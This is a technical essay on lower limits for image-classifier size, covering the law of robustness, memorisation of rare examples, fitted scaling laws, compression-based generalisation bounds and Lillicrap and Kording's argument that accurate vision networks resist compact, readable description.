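The proof is again a counting argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, is very unlikely to match random +1 and −1 labels, because in many dimensions a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every input. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−n × d / L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about n × d / L². About n × d parameters are enough, because a model can store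 every training point with its label and put a smooth bump around each one.

The law assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise level, so it has to memorise some of the noise. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant, or be a mixture of groups that do. The weights must also not be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with unlimited weights that breaks the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) has since proved that two-layer networks obey the law even with unlimited weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

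Distillation doesn't avoid the law either, because a student's trade-off between size and smoothness improves only by a factor logarithmic in the teacher's size. A useful gain would need an exponentially large teacher.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment on MNIST in which networks had to classify digits correctly despite small deliberate changes to the pixels. Accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 pictures and an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters. The effective dimension is meant to measure the small part of the space of all possible 784-pixel pictures that digits fill. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because it is unclear which dimension to use.

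For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. This assumes the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection, about eleven times as many as ImageNet-1k has. The choice of dimension matters even more. The table gives n × d for ImageNet-1k.

| Choice of dimension | d | n × d |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates of the dimension of ImageNet pictures | 26 to 43 | 33 to 55 million |
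| One hundredth of Bubeck and Sellke's picture size | 2,000 | 2.6 billion |
| Every input value at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 193 billion |

The estimate varies by a factor of almost 6,000, so it is of little use for judging the size of any particular network. The lowest row of figures may also be too low, because data spread over a small region behave as if they had a higher dimension, as Bubeck and Sellke point out.

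*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves only a weaker limit, √(n/p), for arbitrary data in a bounded region. Under that limit, a smooth fit would need about n parameters, or 1.3 million for ImageNet-1k. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) notes that isoperimetry excludes some natural distributions, and recovers the original limit under a weaker condition on the data and an extra condition on the model.

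The original theorem also measures squared error, which suits predicting numbers better than choosing classes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the losses commonly used for classification. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that classifiers, too, need about n × d parameters to combine low training error with smooth scores and confident predictions. Other work studies networks that must memorise arbitrary labels and also give the right label everywhere within a region around each point. According to *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), this takes at least about √(n × d) parameters if the region is large enough, which is about 440,000 for ImageNet-1k at 224 × 224 pixels, ignoring constants.

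The law sets no minimum size for a classifier that has to be accurate but can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. It therefore doesn't conflict with EMO-2M, which reaches 75% on ImageNet with 2.3 million parameters. A network that small presumably misses many training labels, and nothing requires it to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke note that one could avoid the law by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level.

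### Remembering rare subtypes

High accuracy on new pictures may require some memorising even without a smoothness requirement. Feldman observes that a class such as "bird" contains many subtypes, for example one species seen from one angle, and that most subtypes are rare. In a training set of n pictures, many subtypes appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n and will probably turn up again, so memorising the label improves accuracy by about 1/n. Others are oddities or labelling mistakes that will hardly ever recur. Because a single example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, the most accurate learner has to memorise both.

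The cost of not doing so is

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of subtypes that appeared once in the training set. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subtypes, where the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype, and τ is 0.47/n. Multiplying the two gives about 8 points of extra error. Feldman puts the loss at about 7 points with ten classes, presumably because a guess is right a tenth of the time. The best possible learner would have an error of about 15%.

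Some evidence that memorisation improves accuracy comes from private training methods, which prevent a model from memorising any individual's label. With the same network designs, these methods reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), compared with 92.8%. They may also harm learning in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

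Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training photographs. They gave each photograph a memorisation score, which is how much more often networks got its label right when they had trained on it than when they had not. About 32% of the photographs scored at least 0.3. Leaving these out of training lowered validation accuracy by 3.4 points, while leaving out an equal number of random photographs lowered it by 2.6.

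They then looked for individual training pictures that noticeably improved accuracy on a particular test picture. MNIST has very few such pictures, probably because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential pairs of training and test pictures | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
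| Share of all test pictures | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures that depend on only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training pictures from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the drop was on the 888 test pictures paired with them, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is good evidence that memorising single examples helps. Some of the benefit is an artefact of the benchmarks, though, because the most influential pairs are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is also unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

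Neither study gives a number of parameters based on this argument. As a rough guide, 32% of ImageNet's training set is 410,000 photographs, whose labels would take about 0.5 megabytes to store separately. A network may need fewer bits per label, since it can often rule out most classes, but it also has to store enough to recognise each subtype. It can't store all this in the classification head. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, 38 training pictures had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network.

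The 3.4 points also suggest that a small network can give up most of this memorising and still be fairly accurate. The long tail would then mainly explain why the last few points of accuracy take so many parameters, as in the MobileViTV2 family. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising also helps a model combine features of rare examples that it has only seen separately.

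### Fitted laws for error and size

These theorems don't predict how accurate a real network of a given size will be. To estimate that, researchers train one design at many sizes and fit a curve to the errors. The usual choice is a power law,

error = b × m^(−β) + c

where m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large the network gets. This can't hold for very small networks, because the formula gives errors above 100% as m approaches zero. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, therefore used a curve that levels off at the error of random guessing, e₀:

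error = e₀ × e / √(e² + η²), where e = n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

The term n^(−α) accounts for the number of training pictures, and η sets the point at which the network starts to do better than guessing. The ImageNet experiments used versions of ResNet-50 narrowed in steps to as little as 1/4,096 of its parameters, and training sets of different sizes. The best fit had α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c = 3.63 and η = 18.5. When fitted only to networks with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and up to an eighth of the data, the curve predicted the errors of larger networks to within about 4.5% on average.

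These constants give realistic errors if m and n are fractions of the full network and the full training set. The table shows the accuracy calculated from them for several network sizes with all the training data, and compares it with the accuracy of more recent networks.

| ResNet parameters | Accuracy from the fitted curve | A newer, smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 million | 67% | MobileViTV2-1.0, 4.9 million, 78.1% |
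| 1.6 million | 57% | EMO-1M, 1.3 million, 71.5% |
| 400,000 | 39% | test_convnext, 270,000, 48.5% |
| 100,000 | 18% | – |
| 6,200 | 1% | – |

The newer networks beat the curve by 9 to 14 points with fewer parameters. A fitted curve describes one design with one training recipe, and a better design can have a different curve. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) also matched larger models with smaller ones that used the same amount of computing, by choosing the width and depth of vision transformers more carefully. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that ResNets needed at least 3.4 million parameters to fit even small parts of ImageNet well, which is more than some networks now need to reach 75% on the full benchmark.

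Several studies fit error to training computation instead of the number of parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ImageNet error follows a power law in the middle of the range of computation and levels off at both ends. The smallest models do better than the power law predicts, because even a trivial classifier gets some pictures right. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to models trained on captioned pictures.

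Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) report the newest fit for small networks in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*. They trained a plain convolutional network at eight widths and MobileNetV2 at ten widths on CIFAR-100, with five random starts for each. The table shows some of the sizes.

| Plain network, parameters | Accuracy | MobileNetV2, parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,936 | 41.7% | 214,180 | 51.9% |
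| 80,348 | 56.7% | 815,780 | 63.2% |
| 306,900 | 66.5% | 2,351,972 | 67.0% |
| 1,198,916 | 71.8% | 8,953,188 | 70.0% |
| 4,738,596 | 75.3% | 19,803,748 | 70.2% |

The plain network's error falls roughly as m^(−0.156), so halving it takes about 85 times as many parameters. MobileNetV2's error falls as m^(−0.106), so halving it takes nearly 700 times as many. Neither exponent is constant over the whole range. The plain network's exponent shrinks from 0.23 among the smallest sizes to 0.10 among the largest, and MobileNetV2's error barely falls over its last 11 million parameters. Extending the plain network's curve to smaller sizes with an exponent of 0.23 gives 99% error, the same as random guessing, at about 2,200 parameters, so the curve must flatten before it reaches that size.

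The plain network would need between 18 and 39 million parameters to reach 80% accuracy, depending on the exponent. OSI AI's contest network reached 80% with 491,436 parameters, using a better design and six times as many training passes.

Alnemari and colleagues also tried to derive the exponents from the pictures. They measured how quickly the variation in CIFAR-100 pictures falls off from the most to the least important patterns, and assumed that a wider network captures proportionally more patterns. This predicts an exponent of 0.225, which is higher than the measured exponents for both designs. They attribute the difference to the networks using their parameters less efficiently than assumed, but they calculate that efficiency from the measured exponents, so the explanation is partly circular.

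Small networks also lose the most accuracy on the hardest classes. Going from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters raised accuracy on the five easiest CIFAR-100 classes from 78% to 94%, and on the five hardest from 10% to 53%. This resembles Feldman's prediction that limiting a model's size does the most harm to rare groups, but the hard classes here are not rarer. All the classes have the same number of pictures, and the hardest are pairs that look alike, such as boys and girls or maples and oaks.

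### Why nobody has proved a minimum for photographs

The proven lower limits on network size apply to whole families of problems. A VC bound applies to a network design that must be able to fit every possible labelling of the data. *A general approximation lower bound in Lᵖ norm* (2022) uses such bounds to find how large a network must be to approximate every function in a given class. These proofs show that some function in the class needs a large network, but the function that links photographs to their labels could need a smaller one.

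A proof about photographs would also need a mathematical definition of the task, and nobody can define exactly which grids of pixels show a dog. The classes are known only from examples, and a model can memorise any finite list of examples. The 50,000 ImageNet validation labels take up only 62 kilobytes. A model that stored them, with just enough information to tell the photographs apart, could score 100% and still be much smaller than the 4-bit EtinyNet. It would be useless on any other picture, but because such a model is possible, no one can prove a high minimum from the validation set alone. The proof would have to cover new photographs, which would require a precise description of how often every possible photograph occurs.

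Even with an exact definition, ruling out every smaller network would be hard. Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they try to prove that no small circuit can compute a particular function.

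## Compressed size as a guarantee of accuracy on new images

Nobody can prove that an accurate classifier has to be large, but if a classifier can be described in few enough bits compared with the number of training images, its error on new images can't be much higher than its training error. In practice these guarantees are weak. The best ones based on description length alone are an error of at most 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet.

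### Why a short description must generalise

If someone chooses a classifier before looking at any labelled pictures and then tests it on n random ones, its error on this sample will be close to its true error, meaning its error on all the pictures that the same source could produce. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sample error is lower than the true error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs and a gap of one percentage point, that chance is below 1 in 10^110.

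Training spoils this argument because it picks the classifier after looking at the pictures. It searches a huge number of candidates for one with a low error, and the winner may just be lucky. But a file of L bits can describe at most 2^L classifiers. The chance that any of them is lucky by ε or more is at most the sum of their separate chances:

2^L × exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

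true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all 2^L classifiers at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks, regardless of the search method. Researchers call it an Occam bound, after the principle that simple explanations are preferable. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the training data, because otherwise someone could assign a one-bit code to a network that happens to fit that data. The new images must also come from the same distribution as the training images.

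Each extra bit in the compressed file doubles the number of possible classifiers that might score well on the training pictures by luck, and each extra training picture makes such luck less likely. The limit on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new pictures therefore depends almost entirely on the number of bits per training picture. Keeping the gap within 10 points allows one bit for every 35 training pictures. The table shows the largest file that keeps the gap within a given size, with 95% confidence.

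| Gap between training and true error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 54 bytes | 45 bytes | 1.1 KiB |
| 10 points | 216 bytes | 180 bytes | 4.5 KiB |
| 25 points | 1.3 KiB | 1.1 KiB | 28 KiB |
| 50 points | 5.3 KiB | 4.4 KiB | 113 KiB |

A KiB is 1,024 bytes. For LeNet's 247 kilobytes, the formula gives a gap of more than 300 points on MNIST, which guarantees nothing about the network's accuracy on new images.

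### A 30 KiB ImageNet classifier

Suppose an ImageNet classifier has 10% training error and takes up 30 KiB, or 245,760 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound is

0.10 + √((245,760 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 2,562,334) = 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.36

So with 95% confidence, the classifier gets at most about 36% of new photographs wrong. The 3.0 comes from the confidence level and makes almost no difference to this limit. Even allowing just a one-in-a-million chance that the limit is wrong would raise the 3.0 only to 13.8.

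Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, name 30 KiB as a size that would give a sharp bound. They have in mind a network with 90% accuracy on the training photographs and 70% on new ones, so its true error would be 30%. The square-root formula comes within six points of that. They use a tighter formula by Olivier Catoni, which is roughly

true error ≤ (1 − exp(−γ × training error − L ln 2 / n)) / (1 − exp(−γ))

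Here γ can be any positive number, and we use the value that gives the lowest result. For the 30 KiB classifier, that result is about 32%.

The network they built was more than ten times as large, at 452 KiB. They made it by pruning 67% of the parameters of a half-width MobileNet and rounding the remaining weights to at most 64 distinct values per layer.

They then reduced this figure with a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces the count of classifiers with probabilities. A prior P gives every possible network a probability before training. A code can supply this prior by giving a network with an L-bit description a probability of about 2^−L. After training, the classifier draws its weights at random from a distribution Q, and the term L ln 2 becomes KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. If many similar networks work equally well, Q can cover all of them, which makes KL(Q‖P)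 smaller than the L ln 2 for describing one of them exactly.

Zhou and colleagues drew their random networks by adding noise to the nonzero weights. This lowered training accuracy only from 67% to 65% but reduced the effective size from 452 to 350 KiB. For that size and a training error of 35%, the square-root formula gives an error bound of 123%, while Catoni's gives 96.5%. Catoni's formula never gives more than 100%, so its 96.5% should be compared with the 99.9% error of random guessing. On MNIST, a pruned LeNet with an effective size of 6.23 KiB had an error bound of 46%, although such networks actually get about 1% wrong.

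### Shorter descriptions from random subspaces

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the network's description by training in a random d-dimensional subspace, so that only d numbers need to be stored. The architecture and the random seed add no bits because they are part of the agreed decoder.

They then rounded the d numbers to a small set of levels, usually seven. The levels need not be evenly spaced. They adjusted the levels and the numbers together during 30 more passes of quantisation-aware training. Finally, arithmetic coding gave common levels shorter codes. With k levels, the file takes up at most

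d × H + k × (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the numbers at each level, and d × H and log₂ d are rounded up. The first term is the length of the coded numbers. The second is the length needed to record the k levels, at 16 bits each, and how often each one occurs.

For CIFAR-10, the best result used d = 3,500 and seven levels. H can't exceed log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, so the numbers take up at most 9,826 bits. The levels and their frequencies add 7 × (16 + 12) = 196 bits, for a total of about 10,020 bits, or 1.2 KiB. Storing the 3,500 numbers at 32 bits each would take 11 times as much space. Recording the file's length and the settings chosen in the search takes a few dozen more bits. For example, recording which of eight combinations of settings was best takes three bits.

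The table gives the sizes and the error bounds, which hold with 95% confidence. For comparison, it includes the bounds Lotfi and colleagues got by pruning the network instead of training it in a subspace. The last column gives the training error that Catoni's formula implies for each size and bound.

| Benchmark | Compressed size | Error bound | Size with pruning | Bound with pruning | Implied training error |
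|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% | about 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% | about 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100.0% | about 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% | about 62% |
| ImageNet-1k | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | – | – | about 73% |

The ImageNet network was a MobileViT. The paper's text pairs its size with a slightly higher bound, 94.1%.

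The method's results also depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 parameters, but it lost this advantage when the pixels were scrambled. With shuffled labels, which can't be compressed, the bound was 100% for every number of dimensions.

### How accurate are the compressed networks?

A compressed network's size is an upper limit on the description length needed to reach its own accuracy, which can be much lower than the original network's. If the table's last column is right, the 46-kilobyte MobileViT classifies only about a quarter of the training photographs correctly, so it is not evidence that an accurate ImageNet classifier fits in 46 kilobytes. The 4-bit EtinyNet takes up 340 kilobytes and classifies 57% of new photographs correctly.

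Some of the sizes also depend on a very large decoder. When Lotfi and colleagues started from an EfficientNet-B0 already trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1% and the file shrank to 1.0 KB. But that file only describes changes to the starting network, so the decoder must already have the network's millions of trained weights. The guarantee is still valid because the starting weights do not depend on the CIFAR-10 pictures.

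For MNIST, an ordinary tiny network should give a better guarantee than the subspace method. At 8 bits per parameter, the 480-parameter µNAS network takes up 0.48 KB, about a quarter more than the subspace method's 0.38 KB file. If it gets 1% of the training digits wrong, Catoni's formula bounds its error on new digits at about 7%, or slightly more once a description of the layers is included. For CIFAR-10, the subspace method gives the better guarantee. At 8 bits per parameter, the 11,400-parameter µNAS network would have a bound of at least 72%, even if it made no mistakes on the training images.

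That network actually gets only 13.5% of new pictures wrong, so a loose bound does not mean that a network generalises badly. A loose bound also doesn't show that a large network is necessary. The theorem guarantees a small gap for a network with a short description, but a network with a long description may have a small gap too. There may also be a much shorter description that nobody has found. Lotfi and colleagues think their compression is unlikely to be close to the theoretical limit.

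As a partial converse, Zhou and colleagues proved that if a training method overfits on average, the networks it produces can't all have short descriptions. An overfitted network makes fewer mistakes on its training pictures than on new ones. Its mistakes therefore help to tell the two apart, so the network must contain information about which pictures it was trained on. They also trained 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Pruning half the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, but with further pruning, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster.

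Lotfi and colleagues also point out that when they widened a convolutional network, its compressed size grew slowly and the bound got worse, although larger networks usually do better on new pictures. The best bound came from a network with slightly more parameters than training pictures. Compressed size, at least as they measure it, therefore doesn't explain why larger networks are often more accurate.

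Zhang and Louis (2025) make a broader criticism in *Position*, arguing that the bound mostly reflects how much accuracy the compression destroys. They found that the compressed networks' training error was large and rose with the number of training pictures, while the description length stayed nearly the same. The high training errors implied by the table support their view. The nearly constant description length is weaker evidence, because Zhang and Louis seem to have fixed the number of dimensions, and the code-length formula then allows little change. Lotfi and colleagues chose the number separately for each benchmark, using 1,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

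### Why fitting the prior to data gives lower figures

Using part of the training data to choose the prior lowers the bounds sharply. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on one part of the data and used that network as the starting point. They computed the bound from the remaining pictures, counting only the bits needed to describe any further changes to the network. This is valid because the starting point doesn't depend on the remaining pictures.

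| Benchmark | Share of data used for the prior | Error bound | Bound without a fitted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 44.4% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | 50% | 40.9% | 93.5% |

In every case, the best number of further dimensions was zero, so the final network was the starting network and L was close to zero. For ImageNet, this means the network was not trained on about 640,000 of the photographs, and the formula adds less than one point to its error on them. The 40.9% is therefore an ordinary test result with a small allowance for chance.

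Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds, though much closer to the true error, explain less about why a network works on new images. All the learning happens while the prior is being fitted, and the bound does not limit the description length of the resulting network.

By contrast, a bound whose prior is fixed in advance covers everything the network learned. The CIFAR-10 training labels take up 20.3 KB as a plain list, but Lotfi and colleagues could store one of their networks, together with the corrections needed to recover every label, in 8.6 KB. Almost no list of random labels can be shortened this much, so the network must have found real regularities in the pictures. A network fitted to part of the data gives no such evidence unless it can also be stored in little space.

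*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares published PAC-Bayes bounds, whose priors were fitted to part of the data, with bounds from testing the fitted network on the rest. The test bound was lower in nearly every case. For a 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior fitted to 70% of the data, the PAC-Bayes bound was 16.7% and the test bound was 15.6%, so the final training step did not improve the guarantee.

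### Tighter guarantees from 2025 and 2026

The newest guarantees are much closer to the true error, mainly because they use images held out of training rather than shorter descriptions of the classifier.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training data and then described its later changes in a compressed file. The file was only about 30 bytes, and the bound was 20.2%. But the network improved only marginally, if at all, after the first half of the data, so this is again close to an ordinary test.

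They then used the compressed network to bound the error of a separate ResNet-18 trained in the usual way. The ordinary network can be wrong only where the compressed one is wrong or where the two disagree, and measuring disagreement takes no labels. Adding the two rates gave an upper bound of 35.1% on the ordinary network's error, although its test error was 5.8%. The bound fell to 17.4% when they replaced the compressed network with one trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest.

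Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, get the lowest error bound for CIFAR-10 among these methods, 12.4% for a ResNet-50 with 4.3% test error. They train a copy of the network on four fifths of the training pictures and use its features to classify the remaining fifth by nearest neighbours, which gets 5.7% of them wrong. The nearest-neighbour method disagrees with the copy on 1.8% of pictures, and the copy disagrees with the full network on 1.2%. The bound is the sum of these three rates plus an allowance for chance in each.

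The same approach gives 44.6% for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Göring and colleagues combined nearest neighbours with features from a 304-million-parameter version of the encoder DINOv2 and got a bound of 23.1%. They didn't train DINOv2 further, and they tested it on about 10,000 of the validation photographs. Their bounds don't depend on the number of parameters, so networks with 100,000 and 100 million parameters would get the same guarantee if their features were equally good.

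*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds of 30% to 56% on the ImageNet error of 30 unmodified networks. These bounds are unreliable because, with the paper's best way of dividing up the images, the bound for most of the networks is exactly the training error plus 26.5 percentage points, whatever the network has learned. A lookup table that stored every training image would have no training error and get a bound of 26.5%, even though it would fail on nearly every new image.

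## Lillicrap and Kording's argument that accurate vision models cannot be made compact

A network can fit on a very cheap chip and still be too complicated for anyone to follow. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we should expect this, because a vision model that works well has to store more detail about the world than people can read. They say that ImageNet networks cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, but none of the three papers they cite for this figure contains it. Their claim that such networks are unreadable doesn't depend on the figure and is harder to dismiss.

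### The argument

Lillicrap and Kording distinguish a network's code from its weights. A programmer can define an image classifier and its training in fewer than 100 lines, and students learn what those lines do. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone can inspect these weights and every value the network computes, but nobody can explain how the network recognises a cat except by pointing at the weights. They conclude that meaningful understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description, which lets someone vary the idea and use it on other problems.

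Tic-tac-toe meets this standard because a player who follows three rules never loses, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows such a short list for Go. Authors have long tried to summarize the game in books, but any short list of rules leaves out many others that would further improve play.

Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to be like Go, because the world is full of details that nobody could deduce from anything else. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. A model that needs such facts has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and people probably know a good deal about each.

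Lillicrap and Kording cite the compression figure as evidence that nobody can remove this detail from a network. They add that even the compressed networks are not meaningfully human-readable, and neither are MNIST networks. They therefore recommend studying what people can write down, namely the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). They also think neuroscience should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

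Lillicrap and Kording hedge their conclusion. They write that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network or prove that understanding one is impossible, or that perhaps only a superhuman AI will manage it.

The argument about Go relies partly on the enormous number of possible games, which is weak evidence that good play cannot be made compact. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. Large enough heaps allow any number of possible games, but a single arithmetical rule gives perfect play. The balloon example has a similar weakness, because a classifier only has to tell balloons from 999 other things, which doesn't require any information about songs.

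Feldman and Zhang's experiments with memorised photographs suggest that incompressible detail matters mostly for the last few points of accuracy.

### Where the 100,000 comes from

Hinton and colleagues, the first of the three cited sources, didn't compress any ImageNet network. Their distilled speech network was the same size as each of its ten teachers, about 85 million parameters. For photographs they used JFT, a Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels, and made the model larger by adding 61 specialist networks. This raised its accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%, but they had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists back into one network.

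Li and colleagues measured free parameters by training in random subspaces. Their result for ImageNet is "over 500k", at least five times the figure Lillicrap and Kording cite it to support. The result also doesn't set a limit on compression, because it applies only to directions chosen at random.

The remaining source, *Binarized Neural Networks on the ImageNet Classification Task* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2016), describes a 13-layer network that reached 84.1% top-5 accuracy with most of its weights restricted to −1 or +1. The paper gives no parameter count, but its list of layers implies more than 20 million weights, including about 4.1 million (4,096 × 1,000) in the last layer. Even at one bit per weight, the network would take up as much space as 650,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers.

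Lillicrap and Kording also point to a possible exception, the compressed MobileNet that Zhou and colleagues built to prove a guarantee about accuracy. This may explain the figure. Zhou and colleagues give the sizes of their network and a compressed SqueezeNet in bytes, and dividing by four gives the equivalent count of 32-bit numbers. The table makes this conversion for both networks and three later ones.

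| Network | Year | Stored size | Equivalent in 32-bit numbers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, compressed | 2016 | 0.47 MiB | 123,000 | above AlexNet's |
| MobileNet, Zhou and colleagues | 2018 | 452 KiB | 116,000 | 60% after pruning |
| EtinyNet, 4-bit | 2022 | 0.34 MB | 85,000 | 57.0% |
| UDC | 2022 | 0.49 MB | 122,000 | 64.1% |
| MobileViT, random subspace | 2022 | 46 KB | 12,000 | about 27%, on training photographs |

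When adjusted for how much noise its weights tolerate, Zhou and colleagues' network has an effective size of 350 KiB, or 90,000 numbers. That is just below 100,000, which may be why Lillicrap and Kording treat the network as the exception. This is a guess, because they don't explain how they got the 100,000 figure.

If the guess is right, the 100,000 is a description length, and "free parameters" is a misleading name for it. The MobileNet had more than 400,000 nonzero weights and EtinyNet has 680,000, and someone trying to understand either network would have to consider all of them. As a description length, the figure was reasonable for 2019, but it reflected what engineers had achieved by then, not a proven limit. The 4-bit EtinyNet is already below it. The much smaller MobileViT is not a good counterexample, because it misclassifies most photographs.

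### What 100,000 actual parameters can do

If 100,000 is taken literally as the number of weights and biases, it is very small for an ImageNet classifier. A dense classification head with 99 input features and 1,000 classes would use all of them, since 1,000 × (99 + 1) = 100,000, leaving none for the layers that process the image. With 32 features, the head takes 33,000 parameters and leaves 67,000, but the network then has to describe every image in 32 numbers. A designer could get around this by generating part of the head from a random seed.

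The smallest network in *Tiny Test Models* has 0.27 million parameters and 48.5% accuracy. People rarely train such small models on ImageNet, according to a Hugging Face post about three networks from the same family, so the lack of results near 100,000 parameters partly reflects a lack of interest. The curve that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted to narrowed ResNets gives 18% accuracy at that size. Newer designs beat the curve by 9 to 14 points at larger sizes, so about 30% might be achievable with 100,000 parameters.

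In *TAPe+ML*, Kurinov and Upatov (2026) report a much higher top-1 accuracy, 88.0%, for a commercial system with fewer than 100,000 parameters, which would match encoders with several billion parameters. The system first converts a picture into what they call T-bits, elements that record how parts of the picture relate to each other. Several small models then process the T-bits, and the system picks the class whose stored prototype is most similar.

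The parameter count covers these small models but not the encoder that produces the T-bits, and the company keeps the encoder's algorithm secret. The prototypes are learned in training and the system needs them, so they count as parameters too. A thousand of them would fit within 100,000 parameters only if each had fewer than 100 numbers. The complete software package takes up 4.2 megabytes, enough for about a million 32-bit numbers. Without access to the encoder, nobody can count the whole system's parameters or read how it works. Kurinov and Upatov's result therefore doesn't show that 100,000 parameters are enough for ImageNet.

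### Does a description have to be short?

Even if 100,000 parameters were a firm minimum, that alone would not make a model unreadable. At 32 bits each, 100,000 numbers take up 400 kilobytes. English text needs about six bytes per word, so 400 kilobytes holds about 67,000 words, the length of a short novel, or 67 words for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A field guide of that length is easy to read, and a reader who wants to check one bird can look up its page without memorising the book.

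A long list of facts about classes can still be readable, provided each entry makes sense on its own and each decision depends on only a few entries. Software and legal codes meet these conditions well enough for people to work with millions of words of them.

Ordinary networks mostly fail both conditions. The classification head looks the most like a field guide. In the smallest of the tiny networks, it stores 65 numbers per class, which set how much each of 64 features counts for or against that class. But a reader can interpret these numbers only by knowing what the features are, and the other 205,000 parameters define those features. Nearly all of those parameters take part in classifying every picture, so a reader can't look up just the few that matter for one picture.

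The peculiarities of individual classes are apparently spread through a network's earlier layers. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, the network memorised very few pictures.

Neural networks show some signs of modules. Researchers at OpenAI found that image networks tend to learn black-and-white edge filters and colour detectors as two separate groups, and that in AlexNet, which has two branches by design, each group forms in its own branch. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2020) also identified parts of networks that perform different functions. But when the same function came up again, the networks often relearned it instead of reusing the existing part. Such duplication makes a description of the network longer without adding knowledge.

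A field guide can use a short phrase like "a horn above each eye" because its readers can already recognise horns and eyes, whereas a working classifier has to define them in terms of pixels. Lillicrap and Kording could fairly reply that the 67,000 words are not a model, since no computer could use them to classify a photograph unless it already had a good vision system.

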